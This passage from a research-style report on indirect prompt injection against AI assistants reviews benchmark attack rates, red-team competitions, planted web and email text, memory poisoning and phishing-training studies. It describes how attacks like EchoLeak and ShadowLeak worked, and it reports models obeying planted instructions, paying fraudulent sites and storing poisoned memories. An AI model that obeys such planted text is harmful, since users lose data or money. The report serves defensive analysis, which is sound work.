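| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browsing | 129 | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 scenarios |

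The first two tests used probes as safeguards, and the third used full auto mode. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, the product it used for the browsing test, never runs without some safeguards, so the unprotected figures describe the model rather than the product a customer would use.

Opus 5 did much better than Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. Without safeguards, browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and 81 of the 129 scenarios. Opus 5 was not the most resistant model in every test, since Claude Sonnet 5 had attack success rates without safeguards of 0.31% in coding and 0.93% in browsing. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on a computer-use agent running Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

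A model's resistance to attacks on one surface is a poor guide to its resistance on another. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test but did badly when using a computer screen. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of the coding attacks and 29.7% of the browser attacks succeeded. Extended thinking has no consistent effect. It cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. An organisation would therefore need a test of the particular way it uses the model.

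The zero in the browsing row comes from 129 scenarios, so the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't describe tuning the attacks against auto mode itself. The injection results also don't include a task-completion score, so they don't show how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. Zenity says its attacks on Claude in Chrome still work, which is consistent with a score of zero if those attacks differ from those in the 129 scenarios or if the user runs a different mode.

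Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed "similarly or better than Claude Opus 5" on every prompt injection test it includes, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes the model as more resistant. Opus 5's figures are therefore a fair but indirect guide to the newer model.

The same card also reports that Opus 5.5, tested as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Refusing harmful requests is a separate skill from resisting injection, and it is the only one of the two that could have helped the model against ShadowPrompt.

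### Attacks from public competitions

Developers and testing companies also pay members of the public to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts. Only about 3% got an agent to break its rules, but that was still more than 60,000 successes. The 3% covers both direct and indirect injections and includes every participant's early failures, so it isn't the success rate of a skilled attacker.

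Gray Swan has since run competitions on indirect injection, called IPI Arena, and reuses attacks from them as a benchmark. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tools. When an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol. These figures support the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol.

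Anthropic also used a Gray Swan benchmark, and gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. This is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because the two companies used different sets of attacks. Anthropic's attacks came from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's also included attacks from April. Both companies tested Sol, which scored 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. That difference shows how much the score depends on the attack set and the way the test is run.

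Results also depend on where the attacks came from. Anthropic warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. Attacks developed against one model will tend to work better on it than on a model the contestants never targeted.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A benchmark made of old attacks doesn't show how well a system resists new ones, because developers can train on the old attacks or similar ones, and a filter can learn their typical wording. VentureBeat made this criticism of the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, in which OpenAI tested only connectors, using only attacks it already knew. Real attackers can study the defence and look for something it misses, as Aim Labs did with Copilot's filters.

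In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including both training and filtering. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. When the team designed attacks against each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

The result is strong evidence against trusting a score from fixed attacks. It is weaker evidence about the assistants of late 2026, because most of the 12 defences were research proposals and the models behind them were older. Developers have changed their tests in response. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security", and Anthropic's Shade tests use an attacker that improves through practice.

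Those tests still vary in how adaptive they are. In the coding test, Shade developed its attacks against earlier models and then ran them on Opus 5, so the attacks were never refined against Opus 5 itself. In the computer-use test, Shade tuned its attacks directly on the test cases. Anthropic had also paid outsiders to attack earlier models live, but in July it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5.

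### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attack success rate of 0.5% looks reassuring for a single attempt. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.394, or about 39%.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters here, as it did in the earlier calculation for the planted email, and some of the published results can be used to check it. For each model, the next table compares the measured success rate over several attempts with the rate expected if attempts were independent, calculated from the measured rate for one attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the others from Anthropic's card.

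| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap is widest where the attacker had 100 attempts. Much of the gap arises because the rates are averaged across scenarios, some easy to attack and others very hard. Further attempts mostly repeat successes in the easy scenarios and failures in the hard ones.

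Opus 5's computer-use test is an extreme example. The 0.54% attack success rate represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If the successes had been spread evenly and independently, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. The 39% is therefore more useful as a warning about small percentages than as a forecast for any one user.

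The lack of independence between attempts is less reassuring for a vendor with millions of users, because the expected number of successes is still the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate. At 0.5%, a million attempts produce 5,000 successes on average, even if all the successes fall on users whose circumstances make the attack easy. PYMNTS reports that a 1% rate in an earlier Anthropic test, against an attacker combining several known techniques, represented "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

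Lowering the rate at which a model obeys planted instructions still protects people. In the earlier invented example, the model obeyed the planted email in 10% of the cases where it retrieved the email, and the employee's risk over 50 requests was 9.5%. If the model obeyed in only 0.2% of those cases, her risk over the same 50 requests would be about 0.2%.

### Whether real attackers get so many tries

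Anthropic replies that its tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up the assistant, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

This reply works well when the attacker gets no feedback. Someone who emails an employee can't see whether Copilot retrieved the message, let alone why the attack failed. Sending 200 versions to one mailbox would also be easy to notice if anyone were looking.

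But a popular assistant's model and filters are much the same for every customer, so an attacker can often subscribe, connect an invented mailbox and improve an attack in private. Radware did something similar with ShadowLeak, using the agent's displayed reasoning to improve its email. The attacker still has to guess what the victim will ask and what else is in her mailbox. Some companies' agents give the attacker feedback directly, as the customer-service agent did when it answered Zenity's emails.

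Attackers who practise leave traces with the vendor, because their failed attempts run on its computers. A vendor that watches for accounts testing hundreds of variations has a real chance of finding an attack before its first victim does. A test of the model cannot show how often this happens.

### Agents that make suggestions unprompted

In most of these tests the user gives the agent a task and the attacker tries to divert it. Some newer, proactive agents decide for themselves when to offer help. Wang and colleagues ran one of the few controlled tests of such agents, in which suppliers plant instructions in their product texts. In one of their three test environments, the agent even decides when to wake up. The supplier's text reaches the agent without a click from the user, but the attack counts as successful only if the user then authorises the purchase or other choice, so it falls just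 short of a strict zero-click attack.

The test used 144 cases, each run once with neutral product text and once with planted directions. Each case had three options, and the supplier's option was sometimes better than the competing ones, sometimes comparable and sometimes worse. In the environment with the largest effect, the simulated user authorised the supplier's option in an average of 9.5% of cases with the neutral text and 86.9% with the planted directions.

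In the same environment, with GPT-5 as both assistant and user, an instruction to favour the product raised authorisation from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding an instruction to link the product to what the agent knew about the user raised it to 79.9%. Without that link, offers of follow-up help did not raise authorisation, which was only 34.0%.

In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues showed the simulated users 43 proposals in several versions. The users rejected every proposal whose technical configuration didn't match their needs, however long the explanation, and accepted 90.7% of those that correctly connected the product with their circumstances. Checking the facts protected them from plainly unsuitable products, but it could not reveal that a supplier had chosen which suitable product the agent would argue for.

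Even under the full attack, users authorised the supplier's product less often when it was worse than its competitors. A smaller test, with conversations of up to five exchanges, measured whether the agent could win a user's full approval for commitments such as unpaid work. Approval rose from 8% to 24%, but this was an increase from only two to six of the 25 tasks. GPT-5, the assistant in the main test, is also more than a year old. The study did not test whether current defences would stop the planted directions. They might struggle to, because much of a shopping assistant's normal work is praising products and offering help with them.

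### The parts of the product outside the test

Benchmarks usually start with the planted text already in front of the model. Chang et al. and Yin et al. criticised earlier experiments for this. Anthropic likewise chose its browser scenarios so that the agent would always see the attack. This makes sense for testing the model, but for an assistant that searches a large mailbox, the published success rates probably overstate how often one planted email will succeed.

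Other omissions make the product look safer than it is. In EchoLeak, a bad answer led to a theft because the display software loaded a picture. In ReLeak, the code sandbox had a network connection, although Microsoft had documented that it had none. Neither fault would appear in a test of the model. Anthropic's browser test comes closer to testing a finished product because it ran inside Claude Cowork, but it covers only that product. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises organisations to test connectors, retrieval, uploads and browsing tools as well as the model, and to record which actions the system authorised.

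Memory is another gap in these tests. In ZombieAgent, a file planted an instruction that took effect in later conversations. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in the survey, which runs to April 2026, tests attacks that build up across sessions. If the agent only stored the instruction during an attempt, a test that starts each attempt with an empty memory would record the attack as a failure and miss the theft days later.

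## What has been observed in the field

A controlled test can show how often a model obeys planted text, but not whether anyone outside a laboratory is planting it. Most of the evidence available in October 2026 proves only that planted text exists. Reports on this subject tend to conflate that with two further claims, that an assistant obeyed the text and that someone was harmed. A copy of the text proves that it exists. Proving that an assistant obeyed it requires a record of what the assistant did after reading it, and proving harm requires a loss that can be traced to the assistant.

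### Planted text on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injection attacks and looked for them in 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection. After a partly manual review, the team kept 12,075 that were instructions to a model. These instructions appeared on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

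The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. The extra cases can't show how common planted text is, because the team asked these search engines only for matches, but they help to show what it is for:

| Apparent aim | Planted texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting programs that read the page | 8,894 | 1,864 |
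| Restricting reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or system instructions | 13 | 10 |

Some texts have more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than the total.

Hardly any of this resembles the attack on the employee. Of the 13 texts in the last row, nine were written to extract the assistant's system instructions and only four to extract other secrets. Most of the disruptive texts were instructions to produce nonsense, such as a string of random numbers, though 157 were instructions for an agent to run commands, some of them destructive. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but site operators planted about 80% of the texts found in Common Crawl, and they may simply want to spoil the work of programs that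 copy their sites. Visitors planted only 220, in places such as comments and forums. Zenity's attack on Atlas also began with a comment, but it was posted on X, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and all private mailboxes.

The method also detects crude attacks more readily than subtle ones. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the texts contained explicit instructions to replace the model's task, but that share is high partly because they searched for phrases of that kind. The EchoLeak email was worded as a business request and would probably have matched none of the 3,963 phrases. The team therefore calls its count a lower bound.

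To estimate the effect, the team asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different planted texts, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the model received only the page's plain text, probably because this format removes the markup showing that a passage was hidden. It was 0.2% for the raw server response, but many of those responses were too long for the model, which then produced no summary. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction but still followed it.

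These rates come from an experiment on real planted texts, so they don't show that any assistant in use obeyed one. The rates for plain text may also be too low, because about half of the planted texts were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends along with a page, and a plain-text copy leaves headers out. If the sample of 100 included some of these, the model never received them in that format. Obeying usually meant only writing an odd summary.

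### Whether planted text is becoming more common

Google (2026) searched several editions of the same archive and published its results on 23 April. It looked for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI agents away, as well as a small number of texts aimed at stealing data or deleting a user's files. The number in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

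News reports often repeat this figure, but Google gives no counts, so the 32% rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Each edition of the archive contains between two and three billion pages, so the number of cases could grow by a third just because one edition was larger, and Google doesn't mention correcting for this. Google's assessment of how sophisticated the attacks were is more useful than the percentage. It saw no significant use of advanced methods, including the techniques for stealing data that researchers had published in 2025, but it expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

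Khodayari and colleagues' data on the age of planted text do not clearly show either growth or stability. Of the pages that had planted text in October 2025 and for which an older copy existed, 66% already had planted text a year before. This figure excludes pages whose operators had removed the text by October 2025. About a third of the texts embedded in the visible structure of a page had disappeared when the team checked again in January 2026.

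Researchers disagree somewhat about how organised the activity is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that ran a similar search, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thinks that templates shared between websites suggest "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues also found shared templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of their cases, but they don't infer coordination from this. Website owners often copy snippets from one another, so repetition is weak evidence of a common author.

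Planted text is hard to define precisely. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on web injections with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands the report discusses. The directive is itself an instruction on a page that a model may read, although nobody would call it an attack.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

The clearest commercial use is what Microsoft (2026) calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt to produce a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations, much as the false memories in Rehberger's attack on Copilot affected later conversations.

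Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free software that its makers advertise as a way to gain a presence in AI memory.

This is a one-click attack, grade (d), because nothing happens until the visitor presses the button. Advice to users can help somewhat, because visitors can hover over the button to read the suspicious words in the link's address, and many assistants let users inspect and delete stored memories. But a summary button on a respectable website gives visitors little reason to do either.

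The 50 are distinct requests, so they don't measure how many people received or clicked the links. Microsoft gives no success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in Copilot. It illustrates the harm with an invented example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that planted text can sway a choice of product, but nobody has shown that these companies gained customers this way.

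### Websites that ask agents for money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a website that criminals disguised as software documentation to try to get payments from AI agents. They filled it with search terms so that an agent working on a programming problem would be likely to find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that it could fix the problem by buying a three-dollar licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the site to nine similar ones. In a second scheme, criminals imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to persuade assistants that the imitation was the official site.

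Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment without real money. Four models paid. In the DeBank test, one model accepted the false site when it saw no other source, and another accepted it when it saw other sources but not the official site. No model accepted the false site when it could compare it with the official one.

Zscaler calls these results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", although the payments happened in its own test. SC Media's headline, *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, does not mention the test, though the article explains it. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, goes further and lists "financial losses" among the results.

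Anyone can look up the payments a cryptocurrency wallet has received. When Zscaler checked the criminals' wallet, it had received money, but in larger amounts than the website requested, so Zscaler suggests that it may have been used in earlier frauds. The amounts are fairly good evidence that no agent had paid the requested sum into that wallet by then. Wallet records don't show card payments, which only the criminals and the payment company could see. The website also showed the demand to human visitors, so even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent made it.

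### Emails written for two readers

Email matters more for the employee's case, and the evidence there is also planted text. On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their assistants. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the message looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the text. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen credentials or malware. Hidden text could make an assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent when it summarised the inbox.

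Only the assistant's part of this attack is zero-click, because the recipient still has to open something. But that part undermines the training that should protect her at the next step. She has learned to distrust strange emails, and now a tool she trusts recommends one. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. He reports no case of an assistant following the hidden text or of a recipient being deceived by a summary.

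There were earlier signs of the same combination. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a false password-expiry warning containing hidden text that may have been meant for automated security tools. In an IEEE Spectrum article, Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint reports recent attacks in which the hidden plain-text version of an email contained an injection that an AI system could "possibly" act on.

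Reports don't always distinguish attacks on mail filters from attacks on assistants. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes messages padded with invisible text, including passages from a novel, so that an AI filter would classify them as harmless. If this works, an ordinary fraudulent email reaches the inbox, and the outcome again depends on the recipient. CyberMaterial puts such attacks at less than 1% of those observed.

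Criminals may be preparing for more attacks. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that they were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. This does not show that they have used the tools in an attack, or that such an attack would succeed.

### Why so few victims are known

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost data or money because an assistant followed planted instructions. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak and ReLeak knew of no malicious use of either.

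One possible explanation is that ordinary phishing still takes criminals less effort. Google points out that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that injection attacks used to be difficult and compromised assistants unreliable. A fake login page can give a criminal the whole account, works against people who have no assistant, and keeps working when a vendor changes its software. The Barracuda email and the Zscaler website are consistent with this explanation because in both cases the criminals kept a conventional trick for humans and added hidden text with little extra effort.

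The other possible explanation is that thefts happen but are hard to notice. ShadowLeak sent data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it leave. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the sums on the payment sites, between one and five dollars, may be deliberately small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's usual spending limit. A company that finds its documents in the wrong hands will probably suspect a stolen password first, because most companies have had passwords stolen before.

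How much we can infer from the absence of known victims depends on how likely thefts are to be discovered. If there had been 100 successful thefts, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, the probability that all of them stayed hidden would be 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The absence of known victims would then be strong evidence against that many thefts. If the chance of discovery were 1%, the probability would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the evidence would be weak. Nobody has measured the actual chance of discovery.

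The evidence suggests that criminals are not stealing much data through public web pages. Google and Khodayari et al. each searched for the planted text itself, which can be found even if victims notice nothing, and found very little that aimed at theft. They could have missed text that was worded unusually or shown only to AI agents. Neither search covered email, which is a better route to a particular employee's files. How much data is stolen through email remains unknown, and a report of no known victims is weak reassurance from anyone who has not searched the right records.

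### The records that could settle it

Several kinds of record would help, and different organisations hold them:

| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stored emails, including their hidden text | Employer or mail provider | How many planted messages arrive |
| Passages retrieved for each request | Assistant's vendor, sometimes the employer | Whether the assistant read a planted message |
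| Tool calls, new files and changes to memory | Assistant's vendor, sometimes the employer | Whether the assistant obeyed |
| Outgoing requests with their full addresses | Employer for its own computers, vendor for its servers | Whether data left, and where it went |
| Payments, and the contents of seized criminal servers | Banks and police | Whether anyone suffered a loss |

The best first step would be to search stored mail for planted messages, including ones written as normal business requests. If the search found hardly any, criminals are probably not bothering with these attacks. If it found many, retrieval records would show how many an assistant had read, and records of tool calls and outgoing requests would show what happened next. Those records might reveal unnoticed thefts. They might also show assistants reading planted messages without following their instructions, which would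 mean that attackers are trying and the defences mostly work. Neither of the two readings allows for this last possibility, but the low success rates in recent tests of models make it plausible.

Investigators can use these records only if they can connect them. An email may take effect two days or two months after it arrives, so the log has to identify the exact message the assistant retrieved, and the organisation has to keep the log long enough. The searches Microsoft recommends for recommendation poisoning, for example, cover a week by default and 30 days at most. They look for suspicious links in emails and Teams messages and for clicks on those links, so they can identify an employee who clicked a link, but not whether her assistant then stored the instruction. They would miss an attack like EchoLeak, because the victim doesn't click on anything.

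A fuller log, recording everything an assistant retrieved and wrote, would be a second copy of a company's most sensitive material and so worth stealing itself. A vendor could reduce the risk by keeping only message identifiers, destination addresses and the amount of data sent, then publishing totals. That would be enough to count suspicious cases, but an investigator would need the full content to confirm that any of them was a theft.

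## Studies of users: phishing training and approval prompts

Employers' standard response to malicious email is to train their staff, usually through embedded training. The employer sends simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link in one lands on a page that explains the mistake. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the efficacy of such training "hotly-debated". None of the phishing studies below involved an AI assistant, so they show only how well training works against attacks on people.

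### What phishing training achieves

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed how 19,789 of its staff responded to simulated phishing between January and October 2023. Each employee received one email a month for eight months, from a pool of ten. The organisation had randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page. These pages were static or interactive, and either gave general advice or pointed out the warning signs in the email the person had just fallen for.

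The trained groups clicked about 12% of the time and the control group nearly 14%, an average difference of only 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the choice of email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The choice of email mattered far more. Among recipients, 1.8% fell for a message about resetting an account, and 30.8% fell for a notice about vacation policy. By the end of the eighth month, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

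One reason for the small effect is that few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw a training page, typically about 10% of recipients per exercise. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed 24% of them. People who completed an interactive session went on to have 19% lower odds of clicking than people in the same groups who had not, though this may partly reflect the kind of person who finishes such exercises. In the static groups, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Staff also had to take a yearly general security course, and those who had finished it recently clicked about as often as those who had finished it long before.

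In an earlier field study, *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found that training could make employees more likely to fall for phishing. They followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months from July 2019. The company sent them simulated phishing emails, and half of the participants saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. The gap was wider for dangerous actions such as entering a password, with 2,730 against 2,155. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe, so it may have given them false confidence. Lain and colleagues tested only one form of voluntary training and left open whether mandatory training would do better.

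Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, later found that embedded training has some benefit, which comes from periodically reminding employees of the threat. Employees rarely read the training content because they lacked time and didn't think it useful. Lain and Jost conclude that even the most susceptible employees fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge, and that forcing them to go through the material does not help.

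Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the rest. Most of that gap exists because some people are consistently more likely to click. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Because everyone who clicked was shown a training page, the records can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

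However, pages that dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious mail, largely removed the increase. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger.

Training looks much more effective in studies that measure what people know. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 69 studies. It reports effects as d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The overall effect was 0.75. The effect was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour, and 0.36 for behaviour itself, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. These results are compatible with a useful effect on behaviour or with none. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Prümmer as saying that the field has become very good at changing the precursors to behaviour,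 but not the behaviour that keeps people secure.

The most encouraging recent field result comes from mandatory training. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues studied more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group (*Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, 2025). Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of that year.

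It is hard to know how much of this decline came from the training. Tóth and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, and the share of people fooled by each of their 31 emails ranged from none to 36%. A run of emails that were easier to spot could produce the same decline. They also report as a sign of learning that about 70% of the people who fell for one email did not do so again, but this could happen without any learning. If every employee had the study's average 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails, about 41% would fall for at least one, and 78% of those would fall for exactly one.

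The randomised field trials deserve the most weight, and they put the effect of ordinary embedded training between a small harm and a small benefit. Interactive or mandatory training may work better, but so far the evidence for this comes from comparisons whose results could be due to other differences between the groups.

### What each part of training needs

Phishing training teaches several separate steps. A user should notice warning signs, pause before acting, decline the request and report the message. Each step depends on something in the situation, which a zero-click attack may not provide:

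| Step | What it needs | Unread email, grade (b) | Link from an attacker, grade (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Suspicious text that the user can see | She hasn't opened the email, and the instructions may be invisible | A message and a link, though both may look genuine |
| Pausing | A moment just before a risky act | Her only act is a question about her own project | The moment before the click |
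| Declining | An act she can refuse at little cost | She would have to stop asking about her own work | She can ignore the link |
| Reporting | Something odd to report | The answer usually looks normal | The message, if it arouses suspicion |

Training courses spend more time on noticing suspicious emails than on any other step, but an employee can't notice anything in an email she has never opened. Opening it might not help much either. Attackers use the warning signs that researchers study, such as urgency, fear, authority or an appeal for help, to make a person act. An attacker who doesn't need her to act can leave them out, as Aim Labs did in the EchoLeak email, or make the instructions invisible to a human reader. A course could teach people to look for text addressed to an AI, but that would help only when the text is visible.

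Learning to spot one kind of trick also seems to help little with others. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked once were especially likely to click again when the next email used similar methods of persuasion, so even falling for a trick did not reliably protect them from it later. There is little reason to expect that experience to help against an email that uses no persuasion.

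Lain and Jost argue that phishing is mainly a problem of attention. If they are right, pausing matters more than knowledge, and a reminder works by making people pause before they click. However long the employee paused before asking about her project, though, she would learn nothing new about Monday's email. To find it, she would have to read her unread mail before every question, which is the work she uses the assistant to avoid.

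In grade (a) the user has no chance to pause or decline, and in grade (c) the chance is useful only if the page gives her a reason to be wary.

Reporting is most likely to help, because the person who reports an email need not be the one whose assistant reads it. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious mail. About 10% of the reports on a simulated email came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour, and employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month study. On average, 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam are counted as correct. A filter handled most reports, leaving about 1.5 a day for the company's IT staff. In the last five months, the researchers used 918 reports of real phishing emails to identify 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 messages.

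Such reports could stop a zero-click attack that takes effect only when a user asks the assistant a question. If a colleague reports the planted email on Monday and the security team deletes every copy, the assistant can't retrieve it on Wednesday, provided the index drops deleted mail. The team may have days to act, whereas in ordinary phishing it may have only minutes before someone clicks.

But somebody first has to find the email suspicious. Suppose 20 colleagues receive it, and each reports it independently with the same probability. In Lain and colleagues' study, employees who often used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails. At that rate, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.78^20, or about 99%. If the email looks so ordinary that each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. An attacker can also send the email to only one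 person.

### Weak training and missing decisions

Critics of phishing training make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that training has only a weak effect, a disputed empirical claim that a better course could disprove. The second is that even perfect training would not help against a zero-click attack, because the attack involves no user decision that training could improve.

The trial at UC San Diego Health is poor evidence for the claim that training can't stop zero-click attacks, because those attacks would work just as well if the trial had found that training prevented nine clicks out of ten. Even if a company's employees never click on phishing links, an attacker can email one of them, and her assistant can retrieve the email when she asks about her project.

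The difference also appears in the arithmetic. Expected losses from phishing are roughly

N × c × L,

where N is the number of phishing emails that reach employees, c is the share of them that get a click, and L is the average loss from a click. Take the invented figures of 1,000 emails, a click rate of 8% and an average loss of $1,000. The expected loss is $80,000, and a course that halves the click rate halves the loss to $40,000.

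Halving the click rate helps less if the attacker needs only one click. If 100 people receive the same email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is above 99.9% at a click rate of 8% and still about 98% at 4%.

The employee's exposure to the planted email, 1 − (1 − r × o)^n, depends on retrieval (r), the model's obedience (o) and the number of requests (n), but not on her click rate (c). With the earlier figures of 2%, 10% and 50 requests, her risk is 9.5% whether she clicks on 8% of phishing emails, 4% or none. A course could still reduce r if it led people to report and delete planted emails, but an employer who judges it by click rates, as most of these studies do, would not learn whether it had that effect.

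The second claim holds for grades (a) and (b), but in grade (d) the user does make a decision, so the quality of training matters there as much as it does for ordinary phishing. Mixed attacks are harder to classify. For example, Barracuda described a phishing email with hidden text that could make an assistant vouch for it. The trials above did not test whether training still works when a trusted tool recommends the email.

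KnowBe4, which supplied the annual training course at UC San Diego Health, now also sells a product for managing the risks of agents. Its *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* warns that indirect prompt injection can get past an AI's guardrails and compromise the data in an inbox.

### Approval prompts and habituation

A zero-click attack gives the user no decision to make, but a designer can add one with an approval prompt. Results from ordinary email suggest that a well-timed warning can be much more effective than a training course. In a study by Lain and colleagues, the group shown a short warning above some of the simulated phishing emails clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 in the group without warnings. A longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly more effective.

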